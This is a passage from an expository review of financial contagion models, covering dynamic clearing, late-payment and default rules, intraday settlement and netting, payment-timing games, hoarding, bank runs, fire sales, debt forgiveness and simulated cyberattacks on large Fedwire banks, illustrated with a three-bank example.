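Banerjee, Bernstein and Feinstein (2018), in *Dynamic clearing and contagion in financial networks*, build a model on this rule. They track each bank's wealth, which is negative when the bank has overdue debts, and how those debts are divided among its creditors. B's wealth is −10 from 10:00 to 15:00. Overdue debts roll forward to the next date, and a bank defaults only if its wealth is still negative at the end of the period. Calafiore, Fracastoro and Proskurnikov (2022), in *Clearing Payments in Dynamic Financial Networks*, use a similar rule but charge interest on late payments. At 1 per cent for the five hours, B would owe C 10.1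 at 15:00 instead of 10.

The result is much worse if missing the deadline counts as failure, as it does in *Interbank Clearing in Financial Networks with Multiple Maturities* (Kusnetsov and Veraart, 2019). The model tracks each bank's liquid assets and a list of the banks in default. A bank that can't cover the debts due now joins the list permanently. Its later debts count immediately too, because British insolvency rules give an equal share to creditors whose claims fall due later. B has to divide its 20 in cash among debts of 90, including deposits. C gets 6.7 and loses 23.3, more than twice its equity. C is now insolvent on paper, but it doesn't default today because it still has enough cash to pay A at noon. The model leaves out what a liquidator might later raise from B's long-term loans and its claim on A. These could cover the rest of B's debts in full, but C might wait months for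 the money.

Feinstein and Sojmark take a position between the two. They track each bank's capital, or equity, which accounts for debts not yet due. A bank defaults when its capital first turns negative. B's capital is 10 all day, so B doesn't default. They assume that a lender of last resort, normally the central bank, guarantees the late payments of a solvent bank. *Endogenous distress contagion in a dynamic interbank model* (2022) also distinguishes insolvency from a shortage of cash, but in that model a bank that defaults on one debt automatically defaults on all later ones.

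The same five-hour delay can therefore be a minor inconvenience or cause a bank to fail. An analyst should check the contractual and legal rules on late payment, including any grace period, before choosing between these models.

Counting later debts also makes default hard to define. Suppose bank D has 6 in cash and owes 10 today. Bank E has no cash and owes D 5 today, and D owes E 90 next year. If D is not in default, E receives nothing today and can't pay D, so D has only 6 and defaults. But if D defaults, E gets 90 per cent of D's cash as its share, which is enough to pay the 5 it owes. D then has 11 and can pay its 10, so no list of defaulting banks is consistent with the payments. Kusnetsov and Veraart solve this by making default permanent, so that a bank that defaults stays in default even if money arrives later.

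With only one due date and no default costs, Kusnetsov and Veraart's model gives the same payments as Eisenberg and Noe's. With more than one due date, they prove that the static model, which treats all debts as due today, can produce fewer defaults than a model that uses the true dates. Supervisors' data may not be detailed enough to correct this. British banks report their loans to one another in five categories and, apart from the one for loans with no fixed end, the shortest covers everything due in less than three months. An analyst would need a record of individual payments to find a shortage that lasts five hours.

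### How payments settle within the day

Large payments between banks usually go through a real-time gross settlement system, such as Fedwire. The system settles each payment separately and in full by moving money between the banks' accounts at the central bank, and the payment is then final. If the payer doesn't have enough money, the payment may wait in a queue.

A queue would delay more of B's payment than the models above suggest. The system wouldn't normally split the 30 and send the 20 that B has, so C would receive nothing until 15:00. C could still pay A at noon, but only by using all its own cash, which would leave it with none until 15:00.

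Central banks often lend to banks within the day to prevent such delays. B could borrow 10 at 10:00, pay C in full and repay the loan when A's money arrived, so every payment would be on time. This works only if B has collateral that the central bank accepts, or if the central bank lends without collateral. A model that assumes unlimited intraday credit would miss the shortage, just as static clearing does.

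Another solution is netting, in which banks offset their debts and pay only the difference. Over the day, A owes 20 more than it receives, C receives 20 more than it owes, and B is even. One payment of 20 from A to C could replace payments totalling 90, and B would need no cash. But C would have to wait until the end of the day for money it now gets at 10:00, and would bear the risk that A fails in the meantime.

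*Multi-Period Liability Clearing via Convex Optimal Control* (Barratt and Boyd, 2020) describes a less drastic form of netting that only reduces existing debts and never creates new ones. In each loop of debts, the smallest debt is subtracted from every debt in the loop. Here, A owes B 30, B owes C 30, and C owes A 20. Subtracting 20 from each leaves A owing B 10 and B owing C 10, while A's separate debt of 10 to C is unchanged. B can now easily pay at 10:00.

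The order of offsetting matters here too. A and C also owe each other money directly, 10 one way and 20 the other. If they offset 10 first, the large loop can shrink by only 10, and the remaining debts total 40 instead of 30. A linear programme finds the smallest total. Banks use this kind of netting for derivatives, where it is called portfolio compression. One provider, TriOptima, reported eliminating more than $1,000 trillion of liabilities by 2017.

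Barratt and Boyd also point out that the Eisenberg–Noe model lets a bank pay its creditors with money that arrives at the same instant, so cash can travel through several banks at once. In their own model, a bank can pay out only what it already has, and money moves one step per period. Some settlement systems come closer to the Eisenberg–Noe model, because they search the queue for payments that would cover one another and settle them together. Without such a search, payments can end in gridlock, with each bank waiting for another to pay first.

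### When timing changes who defaults

In some dynamic models, the timing makes no difference to the final result. Sonin and Sonin (2018), in *Banks as Tanks*, picture each bank as a tank of cash, with pipes leading to its creditors. The model tracks each bank's cash and its remaining debt, and the flow follows three rules:

- A bank with both cash and debt pays out at a constant rate, which it divides among its creditors pro rata.
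- A bank with debt but no cash passes money on as fast as it comes in.
- A bank that has paid off its debt stops paying.

The flow ends when no bank has both cash and debt, and any bank that still owes money then is in default. The amounts paid always form a clearing vector, so the model agrees with the static answer by construction.

The clock in this model is artificial, because the whole process represents a single instant. If the three banks' debts for today flowed through the pipes, A would start paying B at the same moment as B started paying C, so B's cash would never fall below 12.5 and the shortage at 10:00 would not appear. The tank model is more useful as an account of how banks might arrive at the clearing vector without anyone calculating it. Sonin and Sonin conclude that, at least in theory, a system in distress needs neither detailed regulation nor injections of cash, as long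 as every bank repays its debts as fast as it can. A bank that fears it may need the cash tomorrow may be reluctant to repay that quickly.

Banerjee and colleagues find that real due dates also leave the final result unchanged if each bank's debts to its creditors fall due in the same proportions throughout the period. If a bank owes two creditors 30 and 10, three quarters of whatever falls due at any time must go to the first creditor. The timetable for the three banks meets this condition, which is why everyone has paid by the end of the day. Even then, banks may get into difficulty in a different order from the rounds of the fictitious default algorithm.

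When the share of a bank's debts owed to each creditor changes over time, creditors who are due earlier have an advantage, and which banks default can change. Banerjee and colleagues give an example with four banks, three of which default under static clearing. With the same total debts and cash, only one bank defaults if debts to other banks fall due before debts to outside creditors, and all four default if outside creditors come first.

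They chose those two schedules to produce extreme results. In another test, they fixed a less extreme schedule and randomly varied only the timing of the banks' cash receipts in 10,000 simulations. Of the three banks that default under static clearing, one always defaulted, one defaulted in about 98 per cent of the simulations and one in only 3.6 per cent. The bank that survives under static clearing defaulted in three simulations. Outside creditors received between 8.1 and 10.2 of the 12 they were owed, compared with 9.4 under static clearing.

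If overdue debts roll forward, however, the timing of payments doesn't affect whether some banks default. A bank that would fall short even if everyone else paid it in full will default under any schedule, and one that could pay its debts without receiving anything from the others will always survive. An analyst can identify both groups from yearly or daily totals, and needs exact payment times only for the banks in between.

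Allowing late payment helps most when outside income is merely late. In an example by Calafiore and colleagues, four banks receive their income in three instalments. If payments stop after the first date, all four are in default and about 343 remains unpaid. If the banks keep paying for three rounds, with interest of 1 per cent per round on late amounts, only one is still in default, owing 10.5. This result also depends on letting banks pay some creditors before others. With pro rata payments, all four banks would still owe money at the end, though only 21 in total.

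Choosing whom to pay first can require knowledge of the future. In a smaller example from the same paper, bank A has 1 in cash and owes 1 each to banks B and C. B and C each owe 1 to bank D, and C will receive 1 from outside tomorrow. A should pay B, since C can pay its own debt tomorrow, and then only A defaults. If A pays C instead, B defaults too. The pro rata rule removes this choice, so the best payments at each date no longer depend on what happens later. With only one payment date, the model again gives the static result.

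### Default times in large networks

Feinstein and Sojmark study how defaults spread in continuous time as asset values fluctuate at random. Banks repay their debts to each other steadily over the period. When a bank's capital turns negative, its lenders immediately write down what it has yet to repay, which can make other banks default at the same moment. The fictitious default algorithm is then used to calculate how far the defaults spread. The model doesn't generally reproduce the static model's payments, because it fixes the recovery rate in advance instead of deriving it from the failed bank's assets.

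A later default causes smaller losses because less of the debt is still outstanding. In one of the paper's examples, three banks each start with capital of 1 and owe each other 2, and lenders recover 10 per cent of what is outstanding after a default. A default at the start would cost each lender 1.8. In the simulated run shown, one bank fails about 60 per cent of the way through the period, when each debt has fallen to 0.8, so each lender loses about 0.7. This loss still brings down one of the other two banks.

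Following every bank separately becomes slow when there are many. Feinstein and Sojmark show that, as the number of banks grows, one can instead track the distribution of capital and the share of banks that have failed. Shocks that hit only one bank average out, while shocks that hit all banks remain. This suits a sector with hundreds of small lenders, but it can't show what happens when one particular bank fails, because each debt between two banks becomes negligibly small.

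Most real banks have a few important partners rather than hundreds of tiny ones. Guo and Yan (2025), in *Particle Systems with Local Interactions via Hitting Times and Cascades on Graphs*, model large networks of this kind, representing each bank's health by a single number that moves at random. When that number reaches zero, the bank fails permanently and each of its lenders loses a fixed amount, which can trigger further failures at the same instant. They show when following a typical bank and the part of the network around it is enough to estimate the distribution of default times.

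The method works on very large networks only if the banks that could fail because of losses on their debtors do not form an endless connected group. An analyst could look for large connected groups of such banks on a map of the network. All three banks in the example belong to one connected group, because each has lent the others more than its own equity.

*Low-Rank and Graphon Limits for Dynamic Threshold Distress Contagion*, by Feng (2026), drops the assumption that failure is permanent. The model tracks each bank's financial buffer. While the buffer is at or below zero, the bank pays only part of the interest it owes, and its lenders' losses grow. If the buffer recovers, the lenders stop losing money but don't get back what they lost, and the bank can become distressed again. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, five hours without interest on B's debt of 30 would cost C less than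 0.001, compared with 23.3 under Kusnetsov and Veraart's rule.

Feng also shows how to simplify a large network in which banks differ. Suppose losses pass only from small banks to large ones and from large banks to small ones. If each bank's contribution and exposure to each of these channels are known, two equations describe the whole network exactly, however many banks there are. Real networks fit this pattern only roughly. Feng tested which channels to keep, using the published government bond holdings of 116 banks. Keeping only the two channels that the assumed shock hit hardest gave a maximum error about one fifteenth as large as that of a standard approximation with twelve components. It therefore seems better to simplify a network for a particular shock than to look for one summary that suits every purpose.

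Both models can have more than one solution, as clearing with default costs can. Guo and Yan choose the one with the fewest failures. Feng's equations can allow a wave of distress to begin at once or after a delay of any length from the same starting position. Feng chooses the solution with the most distress, which is also the one the model approaches if banks start to pass on losses just before their buffers reach zero. Because Guo and Yan use the best case and Feng uses the worst, the two models' results are not directly comparable.

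### Who makes the decisions

In most of these models, banks' wealth, debts and failures change over time, but banks make no decisions and follow the same response rule throughout. In the three-bank example, B could use its five hours to sell bonds, borrow from another bank or ask C to wait. C could decide at 10:05 to withhold its payment to A. None of the models of clearing, default times or large networks described above includes such choices among its results. Kusnetsov and Veraart suggest that future work add choices about borrowing and lending, and Guo and Yan list strategic behaviour among the things they leave out.

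In the models that include optimisation, individual banks usually do not choose their own payments. Calafiore and colleagues use a linear programme to find the payments that minimise the total shortfall of the whole system. Barratt and Boyd let a planner choose every payment, subject to limits such as deadlines and minimum cash balances. If future receipts are uncertain, the planner forecasts them, carries out the first step of the resulting plan and then plans again.

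A planner could solve B's problem without outside money by having A pay B 10 of its 30 before 10:00. B could then pay C in full and on time, and A could still make its remaining payments at 15:00. But A has no reason of its own to pay five hours early, so the planner's result is best read as a measure of what cooperation could achieve rather than a forecast of what the banks will do.

In other models, an authority makes the decision. Barratt and Boyd describe a 2015 model by Capponi and Chen in which a lender of last resort follows various rules for supplying cash. Ferrara, Langfield and colleagues simulate cash shortages that spread between banks over several days. They find that regulators can minimise these shortages by requiring the banks that matter most in the network to hold more of the liquid assets.

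In a 2015 model by Carmona and colleagues, which Feinstein and Sojmark summarise, each bank chooses how much to borrow or lend, given what the others do, and is penalised if its reserves stray far from the average. However, the model doesn't include who owes what to whom, so it can't trace a missed payment from one bank to the next.

Banerjee and colleagues briefly consider letting creditors decide whether to accept late payment. They argue that every creditor does best to wait if a bank in default pays nothing until a court has dealt with it, after the period ends. C would get 20 now and 10 at 15:00 by waiting, but nothing today if it refused. This argument depends on the court's delay. C might do better to refuse if it could seize B's cash before the depositors got any of it.

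## Letting participants respond: hoarding, runs and strategic default

In the payment timetable above, B is short of cash for five hours, and in most of the dynamic models it waits. To let banks choose, the modeller has to specify what each bank can do and what it gains or loses in each outcome. The modeller then usually looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant would gain by changing only its own choice. There may be one equilibrium, several or none, and if there are several, the same balance sheets can lead to different results.

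### When paying late is the safe choice

Morten Bech and Rod Garratt introduced a simple example in *The Intraday Liquidity Management Game*. In the version in Bech's *Intraday Liquidity Management* (2008), two banks each have to send the other $1 today, in the morning or the afternoon. Both start with nothing in their central bank accounts. They can overdraw, but the central bank charges a fee F for each dollar a bank is overdrawn at noon. A bank that waits until the afternoon avoids the fee but annoys its customers, which costs it D.

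With a fee of 5 cents and a delay cost of 2 cents, the costs are as follows, with Bank 1's cost first.

| | Bank 2 pays in the morning | Bank 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank 1 pays in the morning** | 0, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Bank 1 waits** | 2, 5 | 2, 2 |

If both banks pay in the morning, their payments cancel out and neither owes a fee. Neither would then want to wait, because waiting costs 2. But if Bank 2 waits, Bank 1 is better off waiting too, because paying early would cost it 5. Both paying early and both waiting are therefore equilibria, although both banks prefer the first. If the fee were lower than the cost of delay, only early payment would be an equilibrium.

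Doubt is enough to move the banks from one equilibrium to the other, even if neither has lost any money. Waiting costs 2 whatever the other bank does, while paying early costs 0 if the other also pays early and 5 if it waits. A bank should therefore wait if it thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to wait, or more than D/F in general. If banks followed a fixed rule of paying as soon as they had money or credit, both payments would always go out in the morning.

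The central bank's terms also matter. Suppose it asks for collateral instead of a fee, and tying up the collateral costs a bank 5 cents for each half-day. Each bank's cost is then 5 cents if both pay early and 7 if both wait, but only 2 if it waits while the other pays early. Waiting is cheaper for each bank whatever the other does, so both wait, at a cost of 7 cents each. Bech describes this as a form of gridlock.

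Bech and Garratt (2006), in *Illiquidity in the Interbank Payment System following Wide-Scale Disruptions*, extend the game with fees to many identical banks. The threshold is again D/F, now as a share of banks. Suppose an AI provider's outage stops some banks from paying in the morning. With the costs above, if the outage hits 30 per cent of the banks, everyone returns to early payment once the service is back. If it hits 50 per cent, the unaffected banks start to wait too, and late payment continues after the outage. In a fixed-rule model, the delays would end with the outage. The central bank can restore early payment by cutting the fee below the cost of delay.

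A large bank's behaviour can determine whether small banks pay early or delay. Suppose each small bank receives half of its incoming payments from one large bank, and the fee is twice the cost of delay. If the large bank keeps paying early, the small banks go back to paying early after almost any disruption among themselves. If it delays, they all gradually start to delay too. When an outage hits the large bank, the system recovers only if that bank starts paying again before half of the small banks have begun to delay.

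Banks seem to watch one another in this way. *Interbank Payment Timing is Still Closely Coupled* finds that banks on Fedwire time their payments to match their receipts, even when together they hold well over $1 trillion in reserves.

### Gridlock among the three banks

Each of the three banks has 20 in reserves, and they owe one another a total of 90. Suppose all of it falls due this morning, the central bank offers no credit, and a bank can pay a debt in parts. If every bank pays whatever it has, all 90 settles. But suppose each bank can choose whether to spend its reserves or pay only out of what it has received.

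| Banks that spend their reserves | Payments settled |
|---|---|
| All three | 90 |
| Only A | 90 |
| Only B | 70 |
| Only C | 50 to 60 |
| None | 0 |

If only A spends its reserves of 20, it can send the money to B, which passes it to C, which returns it to A. A can then use the same 20 to pay the rest of what it owes, and B passes on the last 10 it owes. If only C spends its reserves, it pays A 20, and the total settled depends on how A uses that money. If A sends all of it to B, B passes it on to C and 60 settles. If A first pays C the 10 it owes, only 10 is left for B, and 50 settles. If A divides the money pro rata, 55 settles.

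The debts and balances are the same in every row. A matters most because it owes 40 and expects to receive only 20, so if it keeps its reserves, no more than 70 can settle.

To see whether the banks would spend their reserves, suppose a bank loses 3 cents for each unit its reserves have fallen by noon and 2 cents for each unit of payment it delays. Waiting now means paying nothing until the afternoon, even out of money received. If everyone pays early, A's reserves are down by 20 at noon, which costs it 60 cents, less than the 80 cents it would lose by delaying its 40 units of payments. B and C have no costs, so early payment is an equilibrium. Waiting is also an equilibrium, because a bank that expects to receive nothing would spend 3 cents to save 2 for each unit it paid early. If running down reserves cost 5 cents per unit, A would wait even if the others paid early. B and C would then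 wait too, so the only equilibrium would be for all three to wait until the afternoon.

Some systems reduce the need for reserves by searching the queue for offsetting payments. According to the Dallas Fed's *Discussion of 'An Efficient Liquidity Savings Mechanism'*, the American system CHIPS does this and settles $26 of payments for each dollar banks put in, compared with about $4.55 for Fedwire, which does not. In the example, offsetting could settle 60 of the 90 without any reserves, but only if banks can split payments. If each payment must go through whole, as is normal, no combination of them balances, so offsetting settles nothing. Offsetting also can't cover the net 20 that A owes. The Dallas Fed discussion makes a similar point about bank runs, in which there is little to offset because money flows one way.

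### Lenders that call in their loans

Hoarding can also spread through loans. Gai, Haldane and Kapadia's *Complexity, Concentration and Contagion* (2011) models banks that stop renewing their loans to other banks when they run short of cash. They chose this reaction because hoarding was widespread in the financial crisis, while there was less evidence of hurried asset sales or of banks paying much higher interest to borrow. Either step would have been costly and drawn attention to a bank's problems.

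A bank with assets of 100 might owe 15 to other banks, in equal amounts, and have 2 in spare liquid assets. If one of its *z* lenders withdraws, it loses 15/*z*. When *z* is below 7.5, this loss exceeds 2, so the bank runs short and calls in its own loans. In simulations with 250 banks, hoarding by a single bank was very likely to spread when banks had fewer than about 7.5 lenders on average, and once it spread it nearly always reached the whole system. Raising the haircut, the discount lenders apply to securities offered as collateral, from 10 to 20 per cent halved each bank's spare liquidity and so raised the threshold to about 15 lenders.

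A model of default contagion would show no contagion here, because nobody has defaulted or lost money. But the banks in this model don't choose how to respond either. Under a fixed rule, a bank that is short by any amount calls in all its interbank loans. Gai and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a bank that has lost part of its funding may expect to lose the rest.

How far hoarding spreads depends heavily on how much a bank calls in when it runs short. Suppose every bank has five lenders and five borrowers. When one bank hoards, each of its borrowers loses 3 units of funding and is short by 1. If those borrowers call in all their loans, the hoarding spreads through the system. If they call in only the 1 they need, each of their own borrowers loses 0.2, which it can easily cover, and the hoarding normally stops there. Either response could be sensible, depending on whether a bank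 expects its other lenders to withdraw.

*Entangling credit and funding shocks in interbank markets* (Cimini and Serri, 2016) adds a more gradual rule to DebtRank, under which a bank that loses 10 per cent of its equity cuts its lending by 10 per cent, and its borrowers sell assets to replace the money. Cimini and Serri applied this to 183 European banks and found that funding losses raised total losses substantially, especially when credit losses were also at their highest.

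Banks that lend more in a crisis have the opposite effect. Gai and colleagues note that letting banks replace lost funding makes a system-wide crisis much less likely, although a crisis that does happen can still reach every bank.

### Runs and hurried sales

Depositors face the same kind of choice as the banks in the payment game. Suppose A has suffered no losses, but its depositors consider withdrawing all 50. A can pay 20 from its reserves and has to raise the other 30 by selling loans. If loans sell for 70 per cent of their recorded value, A has to sell loans recorded at about 43, loses 13 and is insolvent. Anyone who left money in the bank would share the loss, so a depositor who expects the others to run should run too. If nobody runs, A sells nothing and every deposit is safe.

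Both outcomes are equilibria when loans sell for less than 75 per cent of their recorded value. Above that price, A can survive even if every depositor leaves, so nobody has a reason to run. A fixed-rule model would assume a withdrawal rate, perhaps 10 per cent of deposits. A could easily pay that, so the model would not show the risk of a run.

Fear can also keep people withdrawing money after its cause has passed. *Modeling Trust and Liquidity Under Payment System Stress* (Amouzgar, 2026) simulates bank customers whose card payments fail. They withdraw money only after both their memory of failed payments and their sense of a wider problem have passed certain levels. Both fade slowly, and shops may keep their "cash only" signs up after the service returns, so withdrawals can peak after the worst of the outage, while the system is recovering. Although these customers follow a rule rather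 than choosing the best response, an analyst who assumed that withdrawals would stop once the cards worked again would underestimate the cash the bank needs.

Banks themselves may sell assets and hold cash because they don't know which banks are exposed. *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* (Caballero and Simsek, 2013) arranges banks in a ring, where each has lent to one neighbour. A bank knows who owes it money but not how the other banks are linked. One bank then has to make an unexpected payment, and its failure could bring down its lender, that bank's lender and so on. Every bank must choose between buying assets and selling its own to hold cash.

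If the bill is small, the chain of failures is too short to threaten most banks, so they buy assets and prices stay fair. If it is large, healthy banks can't tell how close they are to the failing ones. They sell, prices collapse, and the troubled banks raise less money, which makes the chain longer. For bills of intermediate size, both outcomes are equilibria, because prices affect the length of the chain and its length affects whether banks can safely buy.

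An analyst with a complete map of the network who assumed that banks would not change their behaviour would calculate a short chain of losses and miss the panic, which happens because the banks don't have that map. This makes the model especially useful for AI supply chains, where a bank may know its own supplier but not its supplier's suppliers. The result applies to shocks that banks did not expect or could not easily insure against.

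A bank may also sell simply because it expects others to sell. Under the earlier fixed selling rules, banks sold only after their leverage passed a limit. Suppose A has to sell 18 of the bond that all three banks hold, and B and C can each keep their 50 or sell them all. As before, the price falls by 1 per cent when banks sell 10 per cent of the 160 bonds, and all sellers get the average price during the sale. The losses follow, with B's first.

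| | C keeps its bonds | C sells |
|---|---|---|
| **B keeps its bonds** | 0.6, 0.6 | 2.1, 1.1 |
| **B sells** | 1.1, 2.1 | 1.8, 1.8 |

B should keep its bonds if C does and sell if C sells. The price falls by 1.1 per cent in the equilibrium where both keep their bonds and by 7.4 per cent in the one where both sell. A stronger price impact would increase every loss in the same proportion, so both equilibria would remain. But these equilibria depend on B and C having to value their bonds at the latest price. A bank that can hold the bonds until they are repaid has no reason to join the sale.

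Buyers can also be strategic. Caballero and Simsek cite a 2005 model by Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen that has only a few potential buyers, and those with cash wait because they expect a lower price later.

### Choosing whom to pay

A bank that can't pay all its creditors may care which ones it pays first. *Strategic Payments in Financial Networks* (Bertschinger, Hoefer and Schmand, 2019) models insolvent firms that make this choice. Suppose a firm has 1 in cash and owes 2 to a supplier and 2 to a landlord, while the supplier owes the firm 2. If the firm pays the supplier first, the supplier can use the money to repay the firm, which can then spend it again. The firm ends up paying 3 of the 4 it owes, compared with 2 if it pays pro rata and 1 if it pays the landlord first.

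If firms can divide their money between creditors unit by unit, there is always an equilibrium that maximises the firms' total assets and that no group of firms would want to leave. But other equilibria may exist, and the worst can be arbitrarily bad. For example, if each firm in a loop expects the next to send its money elsewhere, no firm gains by sending money round the loop. If firms must rank whole debts and pay them in order, there may be no equilibrium at all. The standard clearing model avoids these problems by imposing pro rata payment.

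The order in which a failed bank pays its creditors can stop a cascade. Suppose, as before, that A loses 28 on bad loans, and that failed banks recover 75 per cent of their assets. Under pro rata payment, all three banks fail and total losses are about 91. If A instead pays B and C in full before its depositors, B and C survive and total losses are 46. But A's depositors then lose 36 instead of about 22, and a law that puts depositors first would forbid paying B and C before them.

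Bertschinger and colleagues require every firm to pay out all it has until its debts are settled. This "no-fraud constraint" excludes strategic default, in which a debtor that could pay refuses to. A bank may have a reason to refuse because, as Bech points out, if it pays early, the other bank may fail before paying it back. Under the clearing rule, A would pay C the 10 it owes, but if A hears that C is in trouble, it may hold the money back in case C never pays the 20 it owes A.

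Creditors can also try to improve their position through a debt swap, in which a creditor of one bank trades its claim for another creditor's claim on a different bank. *Dynamic Debt Swapping in Financial Networks* (2023) shows that no such trade can make both creditors better off, and Pál András Papp and Roger Wattenhofer had found the same for pro rata payments. So we shouldn't expect creditors who know the network to rearrange it through simple swaps once the shock has happened.

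### Forgiving a debt to avoid a failure

A creditor can sometimes gain by giving up part of what it is owed. Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Zhou (2022), in *Forgiving Debt in Financial Network Games*, study banks that can cancel debts owed to them. Cancelling a debt can save the borrower from default costs, and the lender may then receive more money through other payments in the network.

In the three-bank example, A has 72 left after its loss of 28. Once it defaults, it can pay only 54 of the 90 it owes, and B and C fail too. If C forgives 9 of the 10 that A owes it, A still defaults, but its 54 covers two thirds of its remaining debts of 81. B then receives 20, which is just enough for it to pay C in full. C survives with equity of about 0.7, whereas it would have lost all its equity had it insisted on its full claim. Total losses fall from 91 to 46.

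B then has a reason to forgive 9 as well, because A would owe exactly the 72 it has and wouldn't default. As in the rescue described earlier, B and C would each keep equity of 1, and total losses would stay at the original 28. Neither bank would gain by changing its decision, so this is an equilibrium, whereas a fixed-rule model would produce three failures.

C can find this solution only if it knows what A owes to others and that B is close to failing, and it has to act before A defaults. Forgiveness is also less useful when failure destroys little value. Kanellopoulos and colleagues find that with default costs, even the worst equilibrium can have higher total payments than the original network, but without default costs, total payments in equilibrium can be lower.

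A bank may also forgive a debt for less helpful reasons. In an example from *Network-Aware Strategies in Financial Systems* (Papp and Wattenhofer, 2020), a bank holds a contract that pays out if another bank defaults. The first bank cancels a debt that a third bank owes it, and ends up with more money because the contract then pays in full. The paper also shows that a bank can profit by donating money to another bank.

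An authority may have to organise a rescue when no single bank would pay for one. Caballero and Simsek find that a bailout financed by a small tax on all banks can leave every bank better off. Each bank would benefit from the greater certainty, but none considers how much its own contribution would reassure the others. The authority may still struggle to choose whom to help. Kanellopoulos and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best way to divide a limited rescue fund if there are no default costs, but no fast method is known that always finds it when there are. The best choice can also change with the size of the fund. In one of their examples, a fund of 0.5 should all go to one bank, while a fund of 1.6 should all go to another.

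### How much freedom to allow

One might object that a model that lets participants behave freely can predict any outcome. In the gridlock example, the amount settled ranges from 0 to 90. An analyst could explain any payment crisis afterwards by choosing suitable beliefs for the participants, but that explanation would tell us little.

The objection is weaker when the modeller states the costs in advance. In the payment game with fees, if the fee F is below the cost of delay D, early payment is the only equilibrium, however pessimistic the banks are. If the fee is higher, the model still predicts that payments will recover from a disruption if the share of banks affected is below D/F and will not if it is above, which an analyst can check against events.

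Laws and contracts limit behaviour too. In 2008, members of Britain's large-value payment system had to send, on average, half of the day's payments by value by noon and three quarters by 2:30 p.m., according to Bech. A model of that system should not let every bank wait until evening every day. *Financial Network Games* (2021) suggests another limit, that firms always give priority to payments that might come back to them. This would rule out some of the bad equilibria in that model, which depend on firms doing the reverse, but others would remain.

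Bech admits that little is known about what delay costs banks, so D/F is uncertain even though the central bank sets the fee. If the fee is 5 cents and delay could cost from 1 to 3 cents, the tipping point lies between 20 and 60 per cent of banks. An analyst should report that range rather than a single number.

Where several equilibria remain, the analyst should report the best and the worst. If the system can withstand the worst, it doesn't matter much which one occurs. If it can't, the analyst should ask how large a change in expectations would lead to it. A bank run that starts only when depositors are nearly certain that everyone else will withdraw is less worrying than one that starts when they think this is slightly possible.

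Equilibrium is a strong assumption. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that even finding one firm's best way to divide its payments can be computationally very hard, so bankers are unlikely to always find it during a crisis. Simple response rules, such as calling in all loans or only as many as needed, may describe their behaviour better. The analyst can run the model under each rule and see whether the conclusion changes. For AI agents, the analyst can also measure the response rule directly by putting the same agent through the same crisis many times.

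## What responses did in a simulated and a real payment disruption

How much damage a payment outage does can depend heavily on how people respond to it. Suppose the three banks owe one another the usual 90 today, each starts with reserves of 20, and banks can pay a debt in parts. A cyberattack leaves A able to receive payments but not send them.

| Response | Unpaid at the end of the day | Final reserves of A, B and C |
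|---|---|---|
| B and C pay whatever they can | 50 | 40, 0, 20 |
| B and C hoard their reserves | 90 | 20, 20, 20 |
| B borrows 10 from the central bank, and B and C pay in full | 40 | 40, 0, 30 |
| A's staff send its payment of 30 to B by hand, and B and C pay in full | 10 | 10, 20, 30 |

A model with fixed behaviour would give only the first row. Two studies of Fedwire show what the other rows might look like at the scale of a real payment system. One simulates an attack on a large bank, with and without hoarding. The other measures what banks did when a real attack took a shared technology provider offline.

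### A simulated attack on one large bank

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), in *Cyber risk and the US financial system*, simulated attacks on each of the five banks that send the most payments over Fedwire, which together send close to half of the total value. Using 2018 records of payments and reserves, they removed all the payments the attacked bank had sent on a given day and recalculated the reserves the other banks would have had left that evening. Payments to the attacked bank still go through, because Fedwire needs only the sender's request, so the attacked bank collects money all day and passes none of it on, as A does in the first row of the table.

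A bank counts as impaired if its reserves end the day more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days. For example, if a bank's reserves average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, it is impaired below 80, though it may still have plenty of money. The researchers chose this threshold because they could not observe the reserve level at which each bank would consider itself in trouble.

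An attack on one of the five banks impaired 31 per cent of the network on average. In an earlier working paper (2020), which describes the method in detail, the figure was 38 per cent of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. Only about 6 per cent of institutions were impaired, but many of them were very large, because the biggest banks send much of their money to one another.

In the working paper, the amount needed to bring all impaired banks back up to the threshold rose from $122 billion on the first day of the attack to about $1 trillion on the fifth. By then, 37 per cent of institutions would have had negative account balances, which is much more serious than being impaired.

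### What hoarding added

These results assume that every other bank keeps paying as it did on the actual day in 2018. Money and Banking's *Cyber Risk, Financial Stability and the Payments System*, a commentary on the study, calls this extraordinarily unlikely, even within a single day. Eisenbach and colleagues also ran a second version in which banks could hoard liquidity.

In this version, the simulation tracks each bank's net payment deficit, which is the amount it has sent so far that day minus the amount it has received. If the deficit rises above the bank's highest level in 2018, the bank stops sending payments until the next day. This increases the deficits of the banks it would have paid, and some of them stop too. More banks stop as the day goes on, partly because payments normally pick up in the afternoon.

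Hoarding raised the impaired share of the network by only about 1 per cent. The three-bank example shows why the increase could be so small. When B and C hoard, no bank gets paid, but no bank's reserves fall. A bank that stops paying protects its own reserves but deprives other banks of incoming payments, and these two effects on the number of impaired banks largely cancel out.

The value of unsent payments averaged more than 2.5 times daily US GDP. That total includes everything the attacked bank failed to send, which would have been missing even without hoarding. The other banks' hoarding accounted for about 0.75 times daily GDP. These amounts look larger against GDP than against Fedwire's ordinary traffic, which is more than 30 times daily GDP. Most of the payments that hoarding stopped were transfers between banks, which might be easier to offset or send by a backup route than payments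 from companies to their suppliers.

Several assumptions determine how large the hoarding effect is:

- **The trigger.** A bank treats any deficit above its record for the year as a reason to stop. A higher trigger would mean less hoarding.
- **All or nothing.** A bank that passes its record by a dollar stops every payment. It never cuts back gradually or starts again later in the day.
- **No attention to reserves.** The trigger depends only on payments, so a bank with huge reserves stops as readily as one that is almost out of money.
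- **No other options.** Banks can't borrow, and they don't single out the attacked bank. If they knew which bank it was, they could stop paying it and keep paying everyone else.

These assumptions probably exaggerate hoarding, but others understate it. Institutions outside the sample, which send about a quarter of payments, never hoard in the model. Banks don't react to news of the attack until they miss an incoming payment, although in reality rumours might be enough to make them stop paying.

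### The same attack in a nervous market

*When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) applied the method to 2020, when the start of the COVID-19 pandemic threw financial markets into turmoil. At the worst point, in early March, an attack on one of the top five banks would have impaired about 60 per cent of the network, compared with an average of about 40 per cent for the year. These figures weight banks by payments instead of assets, so they can't be compared directly with the 31 and 38 per cent for 2018.

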